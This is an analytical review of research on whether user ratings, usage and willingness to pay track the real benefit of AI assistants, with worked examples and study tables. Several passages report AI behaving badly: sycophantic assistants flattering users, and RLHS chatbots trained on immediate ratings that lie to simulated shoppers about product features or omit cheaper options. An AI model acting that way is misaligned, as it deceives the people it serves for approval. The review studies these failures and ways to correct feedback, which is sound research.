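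Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Dubach (2026) calls this a 39-point perception gap. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 80.

A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so running the code doesn't show her that she misjudged the time saved. Her rating could still be accurate about the code.

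The slowdown itself may be out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that in a later study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks late-2025 tools probably did speed developers up, but it considers the estimates unreliable because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be those that AI helps most. The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup of similar size, though with a wide margin of error. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, incorrectly describes their result as essentially unchanged.

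Developers may still be able to tell where AI helps more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the later data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. People's predictions could therefore be useful for ranking tasks even if they are poor estimates of the time saved.

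Self-reported gains have become very large. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents said the value of their work had risen less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier perception gap. The survey had no timed tasks to check the answers against, so it is unknown how much people still overestimate their gains.

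A developer who works faster can create more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and the rate of incidents all grew several times faster than those gains. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a developer could honestly give her assistant a thumbs-up while the people reviewing her code were worse off.

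### Practice problems and the exam

Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) describes a field experiment that measured how nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey performed without AI after a period of practice. Some practiced with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

On the practice problems, the chat group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without assistance. The chat group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as them.

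Students who had used the ordinary chat version didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. The tutor's hints prevented most of the harm but didn't help students judge their own learning better. Ratings collected after practice would probably have favored both assistants over the textbook. A bookkeeping student who gives a thumbs-up for the break-even answer could also be overestimating how much they learned.

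### Where approval and benefit agree

In some of these experiments, approval and benefit rose together, at least slightly. When Luettgau and colleagues gave the model personal information about users, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. These users also had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than people who got impersonal advice, though no higher than the hobby group.

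People also seem to notice some differences in quality. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on moral advice from AI in which few people adopted advice that came with bad reasons. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counselors and others who give advice in their work to compare AI replies with the top-rated Reddit replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The raters preferred the AI replies overall, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. This suggests that raters may be able to look past a reply's immediate appeal, but they were only predicting the benefit, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help.

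In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to receive a well-being app called Flourish or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks with users about their moods and suggests activities, many of which involve other people.

After six weeks, students with the app reported about a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion. Their loneliness fell more than the waiting-list group's, and they reported more resilience and a stronger sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change detectably. Students said they used the app about three and a half days a week on average, and when the researchers asked what using it had been like, 58% mentioned improved well-being.

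However, the trial didn't collect a separate approval rating or test whether the students who liked the app most gained the most. It shows that an app can be both fairly popular and modestly helpful, but not that its popularity tracks its benefit. The evidence of benefit is also limited. Students who know they have received a well-being app may report feeling better for that reason alone. Most of the positive results were barely statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

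| Study | Design and sample | Approval | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Four versions of one assistant; 200 people in discussions, 198 others writing emails | Respect, trust, satisfaction | AI-graded email quality | Lower approval for the more accurate version; no detectable difference in quality |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing or critical replies; 2,405 people in three experiments | Quality, trust, intention to return | Willingness to repair a conflict | Higher approval for endorsement; less willingness to repair |
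| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three assistants or none for three weeks; 1,364 people | Helpfulness, feeling understood | Social satisfaction, well-being | Higher approval for sycophancy than neutrality; slightly lower social satisfaction; no difference in well-being |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation about a problem or a hobby; 2,302 people | Intention to follow the advice, reported following | Well-being after 2–3 weeks | Most people followed the advice; no gain over the hobby group |
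| METR's 2025 trial | Tasks with or without AI; 16 developers | Believed time saved | Measured time | Believed 20% faster; actually took 19% longer |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chat, tutor or no AI; nearly 1,000 students | Perceived learning | Unaided exam | Chat group scored 17% lower without noticing |
| Cachia and colleagues | App or waiting list for six weeks; 486 students | No rating; reported use and comments | Self-reported well-being | Small gains; agreement with approval untested |

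### The pattern by domain and horizon

The evidence for a gap between approval and benefit is strongest in personal advice, where researchers measured both in the same people. Agreement from the assistant raised approval without a matching benefit. The harms were small on average, but most outcomes were self-reported, so flattery could have raised the scores and hidden some harm. That makes the slight drop in social satisfaction more notable.

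In the learning and programming studies, the measured outcomes are more objective, but "approval" means people's belief about how much they gained, not their rating of a reply. These studies suggest that users are poor judges of anything that requires a comparison with what they would have done alone, including time saved and skills learned. Users can more easily judge whether a letter has the right tone or a program runs, so ratings plausibly track benefit better in those cases. None of these trials tested this by comparing thumbs-ups with, for example, software test results.

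The studies of personal advice and well-being all covered short periods. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes of a conversation, and the longest trial lasted six weeks. Some outcomes, such as a business failing or a marriage recovering, might take a year or more.

Ratings may change over time. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use changed how useful and close an assistant seemed more than tailoring the advice to the user did. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use an assistant for social and emotional purposes for five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Reported attachment to the assistant rose by about 33 percentage points among the active users. Neither result shows whether the advice was good. A developer who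 compares ratings from new and long-standing users could mistake familiarity for better replies.

Most of the models are also old. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, the Flourish app ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the Turkish students used GPT-4. Results that depend on what a model can do, such as its effect on a programmer's speed, may no longer hold. Results about how people react to disagreement are likely to last longer, because the researchers set the assistant's behavior through instructions. Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower ratings to the less agreeable version of a much newer model, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had done with GPT-4o.

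## What usage and willingness to pay reveal about benefit

Ratings can mislead, so a developer might track what users do instead. Returning every evening may be stronger evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up because it takes more of the user's time. Behavioral data also covers users who never rate anything. But behavior can mislead too. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, following the assistant's advice did not indicate that it had helped.

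### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Kleinberg and his coauthors think online platforms make the host's mistake, and their model shows how this can happen even if a platform cares only about its users' welfare.

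In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Her deliberate self gets an average value v from each item while she is interested, and after each item she stays interested with probability q. Her impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to it and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Each item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average,

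items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items her deliberate self wants. The second covers the items she consumes afterwards, each of which brings her nothing and subtracts W. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Version of the stream | q | p | Items consumed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
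| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from 5 items to 8. One raises the session's value to 8 and the other cuts it to 2, but a platform that measures only session length would record the same improvement for both. If p goes above 5/6, the net value becomes negative and the deliberate self, who decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. The platform would see usage climb steadily and then fall to zero.

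Making items harder to put down isn't always bad, because such items may also be better. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to a point. Suppose v rises to 2.4 when p is 0.5. The user then consumes 6 items for a net value of 6, more than the original. If the platform raises p further to 0.75 and v reaches only 2.6, she consumes 8 items, but the net value drops back to 5.

An assistant that ends every reply with another offer could keep users going, as the chips do. The lunch entrepreneur might accept a logo, a slogan and a second menu before she notices how late it is. Typing a request takes more thought than scrolling, though, so p may be lower for assistants than for video feeds. The model also assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones, which Sugden would reject.

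### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, share or otherwise engage. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this feed with a chronological one in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 users and asked them about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

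Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so judging by their behavior, they preferred it. But when Milli and colleagues asked users to rate tweets, they rated those in the engagement feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also much angrier, and the feed left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

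For political tweets, asking people what they wanted may well have served them better than inferring it from their behavior. The wording of the question may have helped, because asking people whether they want to see more tweets like this one invites them to set a general rule for what they see, as they do when they instruct an assistant.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each user's tweets, about 20 in all, by these answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users chose tweets that agreed with them, much as many visitors to Chatbot Arena chose answers that did. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced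 the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

The experiment didn't measure whether either feed made anyone better off. With only 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, there may also have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, though a platform could find more.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking a product away is a more direct test of what it does for people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. All had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and most used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT histories for lapses.

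Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. They didn't spend detectably more time socializing over the whole period, but the gap between the groups widened as the days passed. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial.

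Zhao and colleagues detected no change in emotional state, general well-being or working hours. They measured how long people worked but not how much they got done, so the trial can't show whether the reduction in loneliness was worth the loss of a useful tool. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing answers, and other analyses gave similar results, but these problems could easily distort a small effect.

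Daily use was a poor guide to who would benefit from stopping. People who spent more time with AI each day had no greater reduction in loneliness than lighter users, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a greater reduction than newer users. By contrast, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, another controlled trial, found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had, though this may be because people who are already lonely chat more.

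Zhao and colleagues' trial included only people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI. That shows only that no participant required more than $40, and some might have accepted $5. The condition also excluded the people who valued their assistants most, who might have fared worse without them.

The 2018 Facebook experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite was one of several in which people gave up social media. Zhao and colleagues take such experiments as evidence that quitting can increase both offline socializing and well-being. Kleinberg and colleagues are more cautious, saying that people who stay off social media for an experiment don't appear less happy and that some appear happier. People who gave up ChatGPT became less lonely but not detectably happier. In both cases, regular users seemed no less happy after a few weeks without the product.

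### The price of giving up AI

Economists have counted Facebook as a benefit because people would have to be paid to give it up. In a presentation on GDP-B, a measure of growth that includes the value of free goods, Collis estimated that Facebook alone added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the same approach to AI. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Among the 1,908 users in March 2026, the median willingness to accept was about $11 and the mean was $124.50. The mean is much higher because a minority demanded far more, and 12% refused even $500. If each of those people counts as $500, they contribute $60 of the mean. In July 2025, the median was about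 $3 and the mean was $98.

Multiplying the mean monthly value per user by 115 million American users and 12 months gives a total benefit of $172 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that consumers worldwide spend about $14 billion on these tools. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion, so most of the estimated benefit depends on the highest valuations, which are also the hardest to check. In July 2026, Nguyen raised the total to $183 billion in *What is generative AI worth?* because the number of users had grown since March, although the average value per user had fallen slightly.

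Nobody in these surveys gave up AI or received the money, so the figures are stated values, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge are open to hypothetical bias. People still often quote them as if they showed what users do. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to elicit real bids, much like the binding offers in the gym bag study. After each of four conversations, participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to that assistant, and the researchers may then sell them one at cost. But participants bid just after a conversation, before they know whether the assistant's advice was any good.

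Even when people truthfully report how much they would have to be paid to give up an assistant, the amount can be high for different reasons. The simplest is that the assistant is useful. If it saves a translator ten hours a month and she values her time at $30 an hour, she should want about $300 to give it up for a month.

Habit can also raise the payment people would ask for to give up an assistant. Suppose someone chats with one every night. Her first week without it would feel $70 worse, but each later week would feel $10 better because she would sleep more and see friends. Over four weeks she would lose 70 − 30 = $40, so she would reasonably ask for $40 to stop for a month. Over a year without it she would gain 51 × 10 − 70 = $440. For a useful tool the pattern may be the reverse, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect that people might want more than 12 times the monthly sum to go without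 AI for a year. Asking the same people about both a month and a year could help distinguish habit from usefulness, if they can predict how they would feel.

People may also fear falling behind others if they give up an assistant. Suppose ten lunch companies compete for a contract worth $5,000, and an assistant improves each company's bid equally. Each has a 10% chance of winning whether all ten use the assistant or none do. If one company stops while the other nine continue, its chance drops to 4% and its expected income falls by $300. Each owner would therefore want $300 to give up the assistant, although the ten together gain nothing from it. Any benefit from better bids goes to the client. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't detect this with their question, because they ask what one person would accept, not what she would accept if everyone else stopped too.

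How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of willingness to accept. Regular users had a median valuation about $37 higher than infrequent users, and using AI for work added $9. A habit would raise both usage and valuation, so this doesn't confirm that either measures benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave "digital addiction" and any loss of expertise out of their total. The higher valuation for work use is consistent with usefulness, but workers' fear of falling behind could also explain it.

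### Wanting an AI companion and liking it

Companion apps hold people's attention especially well. In their paper on relationships with AI, Kirk and colleagues cite a 2023 report that people spent four times as long on average with Character.AI's characters as with ChatGPT. If we measured value by time spent, the characters would look four times as valuable as ChatGPT.

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this can happen with AI companionship. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging in warmth. The warmest joked,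 expressed emotions and showed interest in getting to know the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions detectably more helpful. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation, which is how most preference data is collected, would have overestimated the relationship-seeking versions' lasting advantage in engagement.

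Measures of wanting moved in the opposite direction. People who used the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than in the other group. They also ended the month more interested in seeking AI companionship, by about 6 points. Their emotional and social health did not differ detectably from that of people who used the colder versions.

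Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something that is good for them. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but about a quarter would land in this group by chance if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for about every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for about every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

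A user in this group might well return every day. Her visits would show that she wants the assistant, but a developer would have to ask her to find out that she enjoys it less than she used to. Neither fact would show whether using the assistant was good for her, so the trial needed separate questions about health.

### Return visits and advertising at OpenAI

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

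Kleinberg and colleagues' model offers some support for this. The impulsive self can prolong a session, but the deliberate self decides whether to start one, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. But a return visit shows only that the user expects it to be worth something. The user in the example above would still come back if the net value of a session fell from 5 to just above zero. The model also leaves out habits that build over time, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant can create demand for itself. Sometimes the best help leaves the user with no reason to return, as when the lunch entrepreneur reads the delivery arithmetic, keeps her job and has no more questions.

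Since that statement, OpenAI has come under more pressure to keep its users. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, as Newsday reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the loss of subscribers remained a problem. Meeting a weekly user target depends on people returning to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) later reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. The wider range of tasks suggests that ChatGPT is becoming more useful to them, but the more frequent use could equally be habit.

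OpenAI has also started selling advertisements. In January, before the first tests, its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said that ads would appear below answers for users of the free and cheapest paid plans, and would not influence the answers. OpenAI promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that by the end of August, less than 200 days after the launch, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

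NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI's rule that ads don't influence answers addresses that worry, as long as the company keeps to it. An effect on usage is harder to rule out. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who asks ten more questions uses more computing power and brings in no extra revenue, but a free user who asks ten more gives OpenAI more places to show an ad. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still earn more from people who make many short visits. If the lunch entrepreneur were on the free plan, she would bring OpenAI more revenue by coming back each evening for encouragement than by getting an honest answer in five minutes and never returning.

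## Correcting user feedback before training on it

Ratings and usage can both mislead, but a developer who knows this might still try to correct them. Economists correct survey answers in many ways, with uneven success, and some of their methods have obvious counterparts for thumbs-ups and side-by-side choices. However, nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from surveys about money, and training an assistant differs from running such a survey in three ways.

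### Three differences from a survey

Dividing every rating by the same number leaves the replies in the same order. Dividing an overstated survey total by 1.35 can improve it, but a developer who divided every reward model score by 1.35 would still be training the assistant toward the same replies. Maximizing

r / 1.35 − β × (distance from the starting model)

gives the same assistant as maximizing r with a β that is 1.35 times as large, so the correction makes training gentler without changing its direction. To change the direction, the developer has to lower some replies' scores more than others'. Meta's thumbs-up model, for instance, favored long answers over clarifying questions. Subtracting that advantage from long answers alone would change which replies win.

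Ratings also have no price, so the developer can't check them against real payments. Subscriptions and return visits are no substitute, because they leave the gap between what users choose and what benefits them. The developer has to compare ratings with outcomes, which are harder to collect but cover both gaps.

Finally, unlike correcting a survey about a lake, training on corrected ratings changes what people will rate next. In the selection model, half of a reply's lead in approval was quality on average, so approval of +2.50 implied quality of +1.25. Suppose training then teaches the assistant new kinds of flattery, and the variance of flattery rises from 1 to 4. Now only a fifth of the lead is quality on average, so the same approval implies quality of +0.50, and the old correction overstates quality by 0.75.

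*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who get used to better AI rate an unchanged model more harshly. A correction measured in January could therefore be out of date by June, even if the assistant stays the same.

### Certainty and consequences

A developer could ask raters how sure they are and discard the unsure answers. Suppose again that 80 of 100 raters prefer praise for the lunch plan, which gives praise a lead of 1.39 points. If half of those 80 are unsure but only 4 of the other 20 are, discarding the unsure answers leaves 40 against 16, and the lead falls to ln(40/16), or 0.92. If both sides are equally sure, the lead doesn't change. Asking therefore helps only when people are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. A rater who knows she hasn't checked the arithmetic may be less sure, but an owner who has just read a reply that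 confidently praises her plan probably won't be.

The developer could also tell users that their ratings will affect how the assistant answers them. In the survey theory, a yes is worth Δ × (v − t), and the tax t stops people from saying yes to everything they like. With no price, t is zero, and a user who thinks her rating counts should press thumbs-up for anything she likes even slightly. If the developer averages star ratings, the user should give five stars to whatever she wants more of and one star to the rest.

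A side-by-side choice works better, because getting more of one kind of reply means getting less of the other. Picking reply A over reply B is worth

Δ × (v_A − v_B)

to her, so she does best by picking the one she values more. Telling her that the choice sets a rule for later conversations might also make her think about the assistant she wants next month. But v is only the value she expects. An entrepreneur who believes her company will succeed can honestly pick the praise. These are inferences from survey theory, not findings about ratings of assistants.

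### Asking again later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tested delayed ratings with eight real users over two weeks. A browser extension prompted them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on certain topics. It prompted them again when they opened an email on the same topic with wording similar to the conversation's, a rough sign that they might have acted on the advice.

Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

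Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Answering repeated surveys may have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made her notice how often the assistant affirmed her. Without a comparison group, the study couldn't separate that effect from the effect of consequences. A uniform fall in trust also wouldn't change which replies training favors.

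### Simulating the consequences

Two days is too short a wait to see whether a company fails after a year. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, instead uses an AI model to simulate the consequences.

In their main experiment, a simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a shop's chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see all the features. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or none. A *world model*, an AI model that predicts what happens next, then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature. An evaluator then compares this experience with one at another shop and picks the better one. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator chooses right after the conversation, without seeing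 this outcome.

An evaluator who chooses early has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues measure the customer's *utility* as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, her utility is the cheapest qualifying price divided by the price she paid. Suppose none of the three televisions is 8K. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it lies, she might be 90% sure that she is getting the cheapest 8K set, so she expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and prefers the false response. After the reveal, she sees that her utility is −1 and reverses her preference.

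Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead brings the evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who could see every consequence. If each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the step before, the part of the comparison that lies beyond N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It accounts only for how far ahead the evaluator sees, not for errors in the simulation.

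The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. On a scale from −1 to 1, reinforcement learning on immediate ratings gave Llama-2-7B a satisfaction score of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71. Training on ratings after the reveal gave it a satisfaction score of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, did less damage with immediate ratings, giving a utility of −0.51.

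Next, 200 people went through the same kind of shopping task with Llama-3-8B chatbots, which the researchers had trained by direct preference optimization.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

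People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on feedback given after the reveal, higher immediate satisfaction correlated with higher utility. For the other chatbot, the researchers found no such correlation. The relationship between ratings and benefit thus depended on the assistant's training, which is good evidence that a correction measured on one version can fail on the next.

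The outcomes in this experiment were unusually easy to simulate, since the world model only had to predict whether a product had a feature. Simulating the lunch company would mean predicting a year of customers, costs and decisions by the owner. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the chatbot no incentive to lie, because its replies can't influence those errors. They found that even a 7-billion-parameter world model raised utility to +0.12. But a world model that overestimated how well small companies do would still make encouragement look good. It would also miss any change the assistant makes in what the user wants.

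The method can also fail when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained after the reveal recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another cost $770. The reveal covered only the dishwasher the customer bought, so the evaluator could not notice the omission.

It is also unclear whether simulated evaluators choose as people do. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. Simulated users did less well in *TellOnce* (2026), which compared them with five AI researchers correcting a coding assistant. The simulated users identified the preference behind a researcher's correction in 66.8% of 357 cases.

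### Later tests of simulated hindsight

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), argues that RLHF can make models indifferent to truth, which leads to empty rhetoric and unverified claims as well as sycophancy. This supports RLHS's explanation of what goes wrong in RLHF more than its proposed fix. Two other studies tested related ideas and found little benefit.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) continued training a small AI agent for six rounds, either with or without information about how its tasks had turned out. The agent solved 77 of 128 test tasks at the start, 70 after training with the information, and 72 after training without it. The researchers had decided in advance to look for a difference of at least 5 percentage points. A single short run can't rule out a benefit, and the study used the information to help assign credit for steps in a task, not to rate replies.

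In *Augur* (2026), four AI models judged 50 product and policy decisions, with and without a simulation of how people would react. The simulation didn't improve their verdicts by the 6 points the researchers had set as a threshold. It helped most in the cases that were hardest for the models, where a developer would most want it. Neither study tested whether rating replies after simulating their consequences leaves real users better off.

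### Blind expert checks

A developer could also ask experts to judge replies without telling them which model wrote each one or how users rated it. An accountant would probably notice the delivery costs in the lunch plan and wouldn't feel flattered by praise for someone else's company. Kumar and colleagues hid the sources of the advice from their raters and asked them to imagine the person following it consistently for the next few months.

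*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) has raters rank replies twice, once by which advice the person would most want now and once by which would help more in the longer term. A developer could use the difference between the two rankings to find the replies whose ratings most need correcting, though the study keeps the rankings separate and stresses that both are predictions. Experts also know less about a user's circumstances than the user does, and may be wrong about what happens next.

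### Following up a random sample

The most reliable way to correct user feedback is to find out what happened to some of the users. Suppose a developer is choosing between models A and B. The developer predicts from all users' ratings that A helps 70% of its users and B helps 62%. The developer then picks some users of each model at random, finds out whether the model helped them, and compares the results with the predictions.

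| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit predicted from ratings | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Average miss in the random sample | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Corrected benefit | 0.50 | 0.57 |

B now ranks higher. Dividing both predictions by 1.4, the right factor for A, would give 0.50 for A and 0.44 for B, so A would still rank higher.

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish B's lead of 0.07 from chance. Suppose the misses for individual users have a standard deviation of 0.45. With 100 follow-ups per model, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.064, so the lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 per model, the standard error is about 0.020, and the lead is fairly unlikely to be luck.

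Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In its simplest form,

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (outcome − prediction) in the sample

The large set of predictions makes the estimate more precise, and the small sample removes their bias by measuring how wrong they are. Poor predictions therefore don't bias the result, but they save fewer follow-ups. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.50 and prediction errors have one of 0.45, reaching the same precision takes 19% fewer follow-ups than using outcomes alone. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the predictions get, so a developer can rely less on ratings that predict badly.

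*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes how AI researchers use the method. They usually use human feedback to correct cheap predictions from an AI judge. Correcting human ratings with outcomes uses the same mathematics, but the ratings become the data to be corrected and the outcomes become the trusted data. Most versions also assume that researchers choose the sample without looking at earlier results. A developer who mostly followed up complaints would break that assumption, though some newer versions allow samples that depend on earlier answers.

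An average for each model is enough to decide which one to release, but training needs a score for each reply. A developer could train another model to predict from a reply's content how much users overrate it, then subtract that prediction from the reward. This would require data on many more outcomes, since the developer would have to learn which kinds of replies people overrate. The developer would also need a new random sample after each round of training, because the assistant could learn to exploit errors that the correction didn't catch.

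### When people don't answer

Choosing people at random doesn't help much if many of them never reply, and ordinary thumbs ratings have the same problem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user and 200 don't. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users press a button, the developer receives 8 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, for an approval rate of 29% instead of 80%. The developer can't work out the true rate from these counts alone, because they would be the same if only 400 users were satisfied and 2% of satisfied users and 3.3% of dissatisfied users responded.

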